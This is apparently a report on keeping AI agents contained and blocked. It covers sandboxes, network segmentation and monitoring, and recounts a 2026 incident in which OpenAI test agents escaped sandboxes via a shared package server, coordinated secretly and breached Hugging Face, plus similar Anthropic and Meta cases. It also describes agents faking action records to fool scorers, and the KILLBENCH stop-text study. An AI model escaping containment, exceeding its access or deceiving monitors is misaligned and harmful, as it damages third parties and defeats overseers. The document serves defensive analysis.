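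Companies also need to practise restarting a system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, advises them to validate a system's behaviour before counting it as recovered. Before restarting its agent, the shop would have to check the waiting complaints against the refunds that staff paid by hand during the outage. Otherwise the agent would pay some customers twice. The shop could then start with one instance and a cap of a few hundred dollars, and raise both as long as the results stay good.

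## Keeping AI agents inside a network

A cap on refunds works only if every refund passes through the program that counts them. Many agents can write and run code, and that code may be able to reach other computers without going through the shop's gateway. Companies therefore restrict which computers an agent's machine can connect to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got around restrictions of this kind and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies and a group of outside investigators have described the incident in unusual detail.

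### The parts of containment

Suppose the shop's agent writes short programs that look for patterns in a spreadsheet of complaints. The shop can run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that has its own files and hides the rest of the computer from them. The lightest kind, a container, shares the computer's operating system, so a flaw in that system may let a program escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own operating system. It uses more memory than a container but shares less software that a program could attack.

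Network segments are groups of computers separated by firewalls that block most traffic. The shop would put the sandbox in a different segment from payroll and stock control. Outbound filtering lets a machine connect only to destinations on an approved list, which could be empty for the spreadsheet programs. For tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends allowing only the connection to the model and keeping the account key outside the sandbox. An agent that takes over the sandbox then won't find the key there.

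Monitoring covers programs, connections and logins. Some developers also have a second model read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If an alert looks real, responders can quarantine the machine by disconnecting it from the network, canceling its credentials, and disabling any software that would start a replacement. They keep its disk and memory for the investigation.

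| Part | What it assumes | What happens if it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The isolating software has no flaw that an agent can exploit | The agent controls the host machine but can't leave its segment |
| Network segments | The operator knows every path between segments | The agent can reach other internal systems but has no keys to them |
| Outbound filtering | Approved destinations don't pass traffic on to others | The agent can reach the internet from one machine |
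| Separate credential storage | Only the right programs can obtain a key | The agent has a key but can use it only on systems it can reach |
| Monitoring | Somebody understands the alert and acts on it | Nothing at first, but any other failure lasts longer |
| Quarantine | Responders know every affected machine and account | The copies they missed keep running behind the other barriers |

If one barrier around an AI agent fails, the damage is limited because the others still work. Suppose an agent has to pass three barriers and each lets through one attempt in 100. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million gets past all three. If they all depend on the same software, one flaw in it could open them together, and the chance of getting past all three may be close to one in 100.

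### Why a shared service connects isolated machines

Isolated machines often depend on the same software. Most programs need packages, ready-made code that developers publish online. An operator can keep 200 sandboxes off the internet by setting up one internal server that downloads packages and distributes copies to the sandboxes.

A firewall can block all 19,900 possible direct connections among 200 machines, but every machine can still reach the package server. If one machine's activity leaves a trace there that another machine can see, agents on the two machines can exchange messages. The server can also connect to the internet, which the sandboxes can't, so an agent that gets the server to fetch something it shouldn't has a way out of the network. The assistant that could read payroll files created the same kind of risk, because it had more access than the people it worked for.

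Sharing information also raises the number of agents likely to escape. If 20,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 per cent, and on average two will. That average assumes the agents can't communicate; if they can leave each other notes describing the way out, all 20,000 may escape.

### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company runs such tests to find out what a model can do and what safeguards it will need before release.

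To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from ordinary customers. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors for much of its other work, but they weren't running on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That left containment as the main protection. The sandboxes had no direct internet access and installed packages through a shared internal server.

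The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198.

Most of the figures on the agents come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had improvised on the package server, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on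 GPT-5.6 Sol.

These numbers are approximate. METR had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of them. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information, but OpenAI and METR agreed on the investigation's seven questions together, and METR took no payment. Six of the questions closely matched ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

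The agents gained nothing from the attack. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks but believed that a second check would disqualify anyone who hadn't found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

### Two months of warnings

Agents had been leaving messages on the package server since May. People at OpenAI noticed parts of this several times before anyone stopped the tests.

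| When | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The later incident leaders didn't learn how much this mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator rights on the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted tests on 7 July |
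| By 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring connected several signs of an intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the attackers |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by the package server's accounts | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs that day |

The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse. Responders worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network, but still advised that there was no need to stop the run. Monitoring had worked, but nobody had decided beforehand that this kind of finding should end a test.

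OpenAI responded more thoroughly in early July. It took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and stopped giving new research workloads the same shared password. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board. But the research model had been in training while the board existed, and rebuilding the server didn't change what the model had learned. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

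### How the agents reached Hugging Face

On 9 July one agent broke out of its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound filter blocked the connection, but the agent then got around the filter through the shared package server.

The next day an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them on the message board. No company can secure credentials that other people have already published. Early on 11 July agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to get into its production servers. OpenAI found that the agents ran commands on 41 of those servers and copied four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after running their first commands, they had administrator access to several groups of servers.

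Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) shows that 7,677 of them took place on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Other organisations were affected too. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used exposed credentials to access four accounts on four outside services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, but didn't breach Modal's own platform. JFrog, which makes the package-server software, had to fix several flaws the agents had discovered. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models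 or datasets.

### Detection and cut-off

Hugging Face acted first, closing the flaws, cancelling the affected credentials and rebuilding the servers that the agents had controlled. METR found that Hugging Face also asked Modal to shut the agents out of the hijacked application. The last action on record came at 14:14 on 13 July, almost 58 hours after the first break-in.

A large share of the agents had already stopped before then, all at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. They included all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped but thinks an outside process probably ended them. It is therefore hard to say how much further the agents would have gone if Hugging Face had been slower.

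Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI to analyse the attack logs, but the filters on the commercial hosted models they tried first blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own hardware. A company that expects to investigate an incident with AI should test its chosen model on logs like these beforehand.

On 17 July, after Hugging Face had published its account, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July. At 14:43 agents were reading 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's credential stores, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. The two investigations came together the next day, when responders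 found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down programs the agents had created, disabled 311 areas of the package server that carried their messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially denied its research sandboxes all outbound access. It later removed the package server from that environment. OpenAI had reported all work with the agents' model family shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still in light use.

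OpenAI began stopping the tests more than eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July. Only the last five and a half hours came after the alert of 19 July, so slow detection seems to account for about 98 per cent of the delay. But OpenAI's staff had been alerted to an earlier stage of the same behaviour on 27 June. The delay from that alert was 22 days, and much of it was due to indecision. A faster off switch would have shortened either delay very little.

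### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new network rules limit outbound traffic from its research computers to a short list of destinations. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another system. Separate firewalls enforce the rules, and technical controls are meant to keep a compromised program from changing them. Untrusted code must now run in virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and another around its group of servers. OpenAI designed this assuming that agents may take over a whole group of servers.

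Shared services are still the difficult part. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing them, but some high-risk work may still use a service that supplies cached internet content. In May, agents used a service of this kind to write to Hugging Face's website. The new version presumably has tighter controls, but many sandboxes can still reach the same service.

OpenAI's monitors now page security and research staff at any hour about the most severe cases. Under the 30-minute rule mentioned earlier, responders should then pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown with no human involved.

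On 27 June the staff on call knew roughly what was happening but weren't convinced that it was serious, so the test went on. Under the new rule, the same doubt should lead to a pause. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the tests would have stopped at about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI allows up to another 30 minutes for some notifications to go out, but even with that delay the tests would have stopped before the secrets were read.

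Anthropic's version is faster. When its classifier flags an attempt to escape from a test environment, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can stop damage that takes only seconds, but only if the classifier detects the attempt. A 30-minute review is better for strange behaviour that nobody has trained a classifier to catch. A developer could use both, especially in testing, where a false alarm wastes some computing time and causes a delay.

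### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible. The breach began early on 11 July, so the monitoring would have had to page the team by early on 10 July. By then, agents had been writing to each other for more than 36 hours, and two had broken out of their sandboxes. The agents often described their actions in plain words.

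The evidence for the claim is weaker than it sounds, though, because OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to find this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and then tested the monitor on the same incident. Almost any detector does well on the case its developers had in mind. A fairer test would use escapes the developers hadn't seen.

OpenAI also didn't publish a false-alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent in 1,000, a run of 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms, and responders would have half an hour to deal with each. People under that pressure may dismiss alerts too readily. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives.

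Reading the chain of thought works only as long as agents write their plans in it. METR found faked records of actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, which all came from small tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and seemed to assume it wouldn't read their reasoning, so they discussed the deception openly there. Developers try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, because that could teach it to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic admits that it accidentally rewarded or punished models for their chain of thought in some training runs.

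Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim, because METR's investigation did not cover safeguards or planned fixes. The monitor probably would have sent a page in time. But the person who received it would still have had to act on it to protect Hugging Face, and a correct alert in June had changed nothing. The new pause rule therefore seems at least as important as the better monitor.

### What Anthropic and Meta found

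OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the access.

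In these cases the agents could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that builds test environments, had left supposedly sealed machines connected. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

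The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but reasoned its way out of the suspicion, while a newer research model stopped. Three incidents are too few to show a trend, but they show that a model's own judgement is an unreliable barrier.

Anthropic concluded that it had "largely been relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. It also wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a statement that there is no internet may be false. Before the incidents, it had already set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and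 retired some shared internal services. It admits that this earlier work overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a test and broken into another company, as Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in a letter asking Meta about its safeguards. Irregular had run that test too, and told Reuters that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported, with no sandbox escape, according to The News. Because the two competing developers relied on the same supplier, one mistake exposed both. OpenAI's package server created a similar problem, but in this case the shared service was a company.

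### Poor security or stronger agents?

The Hugging Face incident can be read as an ordinary failure of security engineering. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same password to one server with a route to the internet, ran no chain-of-thought monitoring on a dangerous test, and left the test running after an alert. On 19 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's machines through an already public operating-system flaw. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the main lesson is about the system's design, because a connection that OpenAI had allowed became a path to the internet. A commenter on Hugging Face's website argued that human security testers already use every technique involved.

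OpenAI sees the incident as a sign that agents have changed what isolation must withstand. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a major warning. OpenAI has some interest in this view, since it draws attention to its models' extraordinary abilities rather than to the alarm its staff didn't act on. But it also published the embarrassing details and acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

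The security failures explain why the incident lasted so long, and ending the test on 27 June would probably have prevented it. But those failures don't fully explain what happened after the repairs of early July. OpenAI had found a serious flaw, blocked it and rebuilt the server, which is normal good practice. Within days, agents had found another flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. METR thinks the group achieved things a single agent probably couldn't have, partly because some agents were willing to ruin their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Human attackers can do all of this, but few organisations have had to plan for hundreds of them working inside their networks around the clock.

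It therefore makes sense for developers testing their most capable models to assume that agents will get out of any single sandbox, and to make sure that one new flaw isn't enough for them to reach the internet. This slows development. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company checked its safeguards.

Most businesses face a smaller risk because they use models with the safeguards on. In OpenAI's own experiments, its usual product set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. The shop can easily reduce the risk further by leaving out tools for running code and installing packages, which its refund agent doesn't need.

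## Blocking by websites, platforms and network operators

When agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company shut them out of its servers a week before it learned whose they were. It had not built the agents and had no contract with whoever ran them. Any organisation whose services an agent uses can do something similar without the developer's help, because it controls its own systems.

The shop runs its own agent for complaints, but other people's agents also visit its website. Some compare kettle prices or place orders for their users, while others may be trying stolen passwords. The shop can block these agents, and so can several companies that stand between an agent and the things it acts on.

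| Who | What they can see | What they can refuse | What else this may disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Network address, declared name, behaviour and any login | A page, a login or an order | Human visitors who look like agents |
| App store | The app and its developer's account | New downloads, often in one country only | Harmless uses of the same app |
| Payment firm | The card, the seller and the amount | One payment, or the seller's whole account | The seller's lawful sales |
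| Domain registrar | An internet name and who registered it | The use of that name | Email and every other page under the name |
| Internet provider | The names and addresses its customers connect to | A lookup of the name, or all traffic to an address | Unrelated sites at the same address |

A website can block access most selectively because its server answers each request separately. An internet provider usually can't read encrypted requests, so it can block a chatbot's whole website but not one kind of question. An app store can stop new downloads, but copies already installed usually keep working.

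### How a website recognises an agent

Every request to a website comes from a network address. If the address belongs to a cloud company, the visitor is probably a program, since people mostly browse from home, work or a phone. But the cloud company rents its addresses to many customers, so it is hard to tell whose program it is. Meunier and Major (2026) add in a draft internet standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, that a program's operator can buy its own addresses, but that this is expensive and the addresses may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

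Programs also declare a name in a line of text called the user-agent string, but they can write anything there, including the name of somebody else's agent. Even an honest operator may have a reason not to name its agent there, because many agents work inside an ordinary browser such as Chromium and send that browser's name so that pages display properly.

A visitor's behaviour is harder to fake than its declared identity. A visitor that opens forty pages in two seconds is not a person, but a slower agent may look like one. Suppose an online shop gets a million visits a day, 1 per cent of them from agents. If its test catches 95 per cent of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones, the shop will block 9,500 visits by agents and 9,900 by people. Loosening the test would block fewer people but let more agents through.

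### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposal to give agents a name that others can't forge. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it.

The operator of an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the private key and attaches the web address and an expiry time. The website fetches the public key from that address, saves a copy for later requests, and uses the key to check the signature. It can then count, limit or block requests from that operator, whichever network address they come from.

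The simplest valid signature covers the name of the receiving website but not the page or the contents of the request. Someone who intercepts it can therefore reuse it at the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites and already checks these signatures, recommends about one minute, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*.

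The draft provides no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can take the key down, but each website will keep accepting it until the site's saved copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. The shop had the same problem with its hour-long tokens, but it could shorten their lifetime, whereas an agent's operator has no way to warn the websites.

A valid signature proves only that somebody holding the operator's key signed the request. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless, or which person it is working for. Meunier and Major write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". If websites block an operator's web address, the operator can replace it with a new one.

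A hidden agent can leave its requests unsigned. Ordinary browsers don't sign theirs either, so a shop that refused every unsigned request would turn away its human customers too.

Signing is still useful because sites can give signed agents better access. The shop could let a signed price-comparison agent read 10,000 pages an hour and limit unsigned visitors to 100. The operator would then have a reason to sign and something to lose if its agent misbehaved. The web address would also give the shop a starting point for finding someone to contact, which Hugging Face didn't have.

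By late 2026 some companies were using Web Bot Auth, but it wasn't finished. The working group had meant to submit its main specification for approval by the end of April, but the first official draft is dated September. According to that draft, most web requests carry no signature. Engineers from Cloudflare, Google and Amazon have worked on the draft or on a companion proposal for a registry of agents, so the system has support from large companies that run bots and large companies that block them.

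### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI search company Perplexity shows how hard it is to keep out an agent that doesn't identify itself. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant by a name that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

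According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon then put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet to evade it.

In November Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. It accused Perplexity of secretly accessing customers' accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Perplexity had already rejected these claims and said Amazon was using its market dominance to stifle competition.

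The case came to depend on how Comet works. When a user asks for a kettle, the assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the user's browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers analyse it and send back instructions for the next step, which the assistant carries out in the browser. Only the browser, on the user's computer, contacts Amazon. The user's password also stays on that computer, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed in support of Perplexity. Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's usual IP address and browser, often with the customer's login.

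A district judge ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to stop using its AI browser, Comet, for purchases on Amazon while the case continued, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order before it took effect and threw it out on 4 August. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read this to mean a person. They held that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI browser.

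The judges kept their ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Courts might treat an agent differently if it contacts a website from its developer's own servers. Amazon can still restrict its customers' use of agents through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This accusation could matter a great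 deal if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the August ruling depended on that.

The contract claim has some chance of success. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from the networking site LinkedIn. hiQ won an appeal under the anti-hacking law but later lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages.

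Amazon says its technical barrier lasted less than a day. The court's order never took effect, and Amazon and Perplexity were still in court thirteen months after the barrier went up. The ruling may also lead to more agents that are hard to recognise. Miller (2026) writes in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules* that it could give developers a powerful incentive to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices.

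Amazon has had at least some success blocking Muse, an AI assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to take it out of Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the assistant on the evening of 20 September. Users saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent had broken Amazon's conditions. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, so Amazon must have recognised it some other way. Amazon also says Muse appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

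### Blocks across a whole country

Governments have gone further and had whole AI services blocked. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. On 30 January the Garante, dissatisfied with DeepSeek's answer, ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. But people who had already installed the app could keep using it, and because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, other companies could offer the same model to Italians.

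South Korea's privacy regulator got a clearer result from a similar measure. New downloads of DeepSeek's app stopped there in mid-February 2025 and resumed in late April, after the company revised its privacy policy.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia's block lasted from 10 January to 1 February, and Malaysia's from 11 to 23 January. Users could get round a block with a VPN. If their internet provider had only stopped looking up Grok's domain name, they could also switch to a foreign domain name lookup (DNS) service. Grok was also built into the social network X, which stayed available in both countries.

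X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The blocks may have contributed to the decision, but authorities in Britain and California had also opened investigations that week.

These blocks were more useful as pressure on a company than as containment. DeepSeek and X both had customers to lose, but a hijacked agent, or one whose operator has disappeared, has nobody in charge who would respond to that pressure. A determined user can also get around a block with just a VPN. A government could prevent this by shutting down the country's internet, but that would also disconnect hospitals and banks.

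### Text that tells an agent to stop

A website that can't recognise a hidden agent can still put text where the agent will read it. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to test whether such text can make a malicious agent halt. They gave agents 550 harmful requests on seven test websites. The tasks included collecting people's contact details, writing divisive posts and looking for security flaws. The second page each agent opened contained text meant to stop it.

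The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6, and on a version of Qwen3.5 without its safety training. Some agents could also see images of the pages. Others had standing instructions to ignore any message on a page that told them to stop.

Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of text. The first was a direct command, and the second was a legal warning that cited real laws. The third came from an automated search for wording that would lead a model to conclude that its task was illegitimate. The fourth was a string of characters tuned to make a different model refuse. The researchers also ran agents on 250 harmless tasks to see whether the texts would stop those too.

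| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 79% |
| Wording chosen by automated search | 47% | 22% |
| Direct command | 46% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 23% | 1.6% |
| Tuned string of characters | 4% | 48% |

The middle column leaves out runs in which the agent refused before it reached the text. If 20 agents out of 100 refuse at the start and 40 of the other 80 stop as soon as they read the text, the rate is 50 per cent.

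Results varied widely around the averages. The searched wording halted 98 per cent of runs by the Grok-4.3 agent that could see images. Across all four texts, the average was 46 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 9 per cent for Gemma4. When the agents were told to ignore such messages, the searched wording halted 16 per cent of runs. The legal warning halted 73 per cent of runs by the basic GPT-5.2 agent but almost none by the model without safety training. The searched wording halted 39 per cent of that model's runs.

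The results vary this much because text on a page works only if the model reads it and stops in response. The text is in effect a prompt injection that the website uses for defence. Developers are trying to make their agents ignore instructions on web pages, and the better they do this, the less likely these texts are to work. An attacker can already remove most of the effect by giving the agent a standing instruction to ignore such messages.

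Real websites would probably get lower rates than KILLBENCH did, because the benchmark made sure every agent saw the text, whereas a real agent may skip the page or read only part of it. Lee and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so small differences, such as that between 46 and 47 per cent, mean little.

The harm to lawful agents is a bigger problem for the shop. Suppose 1,000 agents visit in a day and ten of them are malicious. At the rates for GPT-5.2, the searched wording would immediately halt about five of the ten, but it would also make about 560 of the other 990 fail at tasks they would otherwise have completed. Lee and colleagues suggest using this kind of text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and bulk downloads. That would reduce the harm, but on those pages the shop could instead ask for a code from the customer's phone, which doesn't depend on how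 the agent's model responds to text.

### Who else gets blocked

Blocking a network address affects everyone who uses it. A mobile operator may put hundreds of customers behind one address. If an online shop blocks that address because of one badly behaved agent, the other customers can't use the shop and won't know why. Blocking a cloud company's addresses keeps out many agents at once, but also the employees of businesses that send their web traffic through that cloud.

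Some tools that people rely on to use the web also read or change pages automatically. EFF argues that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law would have let websites forbid password managers and screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. In 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of a small alternative browser under anti-hacking laws because their product changed how Facebook's site looked and worked. Lee and colleagues propose hiding the texts in KILLBENCH in parts of a page that sighted visitors don't see but that agents receive through the accessibility tree. Screen readers use the same tree, so a blind customer might hear a message meant for a malicious agent.

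Journalists and researchers use automated tools to investigate companies that might want to block those tools. EFF cites ProPublica reporters who used a program that imitated an Amazon shopper and found that the site's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Researchers who studied Airbnb with automated browsers found that hosts were less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. In the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the institute and two civil-liberties groups warned that Amazon's legal argument would discourage such work.

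Commercial motives make it harder to judge whether a block is justified. Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while an outside agent could find the same kettle for less elsewhere. EFF cites an estimate that US airlines cost travellers $7.3 billion a year by undermining fare-comparison services. Web Bot Auth could add to this problem if a few large traffic-filtering companies came to decide which signed agents websites should trust, because a new agent might then be shut out of thousands of sites at once.

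Amazon's position is still reasonable in principle. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman agrees that websites need the power to repel attacks, but he expects them to claim more power than they need. Relying on terms of service also moves the legal risk to customers, who may not know that a site forbids the assistant built into their browser.

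The shop can avoid much of this by restricting actions instead of visitors. It can limit each account to five orders an hour and ask for a code from the customer's phone before changing a delivery address. It can also keep its customer list off the website. These limits would rarely affect a person using a screen reader, but they would apply to a hidden agent on every account it used, even if the shop never identified it as an agent.

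## Cutting off computing power

The company that runs an agent's computers can stop everything the agent does on them, whether or not any website has recognised it, whereas a website can turn the agent away only when it visits. Cutting off computing power doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction, because a program can't run without a processor.

### What a large model needs

Large models run on accelerators, chips designed to do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, a common one, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The model's weights must fit into the memory of the chips that run it, along with some working memory for each conversation. A rough estimate is:

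*memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + conversations × working memory per conversation*

Suppose the shop's model has a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, and each takes one byte to store. Each of its 200 instances handles one complaint and uses 1 GB of working memory. The instances can share one loaded set of weights, so together they need 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 GB, which takes 15 H100s.

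| Illustrative model | Weights | Working memory | Total | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 200 GB for 200 conversations | 1,200 GB | Two servers with eight accelerators each |
| 70 billion parameters, half a byte each | 35 GB | 1 GB for one conversation | 36 GB | A powerful desktop computer |
| 8 billion parameters, half a byte each | 4 GB | 1 GB for one conversation | 5 GB | An ordinary laptop |

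The two servers cost several hundred thousand dollars. At full load they draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as seven kettles running continuously, and they need enough cooling to remove that heat. Most businesses therefore rent accelerators from a cloud company, which can end the rental.

The limit can change. Storing the largest model at half a byte per parameter would shrink its weights to 500 GB, though with some loss of quality, and a user who accepts slow output can run a model from ordinary computer memory. Small models also keep improving. Control over data centres therefore works better on the most capable current models than on those that were most capable a few years earlier.

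A few companies hold much of this control. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited a competition regulator's estimate that Amazon and Microsoft have 70 to 80 per cent of Britain's public cloud market. Contacting these two companies could therefore be enough to reach most of the country's rented computers, including those that banks and government departments depend on.

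### How a cloud company stops a customer

Suppose someone rents 16 accelerators, runs an open-weight model on them and uses it to try stolen passwords on shops' websites. The model's developer has no account to close, because the person is running the model themselves. One of the shops sends the cloud company the network address the attack came from and the time it happened.

The company first has to link that address to a customer. Cloud companies move addresses between customers, sometimes within minutes, so a report with the wrong time zone can point to an innocent business. If the account belongs to a reseller, the company also has to ask the reseller which customer was using the machine.

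Next, the company suspends the account, so that its holder can't start machines or change settings. Machines already running may carry on, so the company has to stop them separately. It also has to switch off any rule that automatically replaces a stopped machine.

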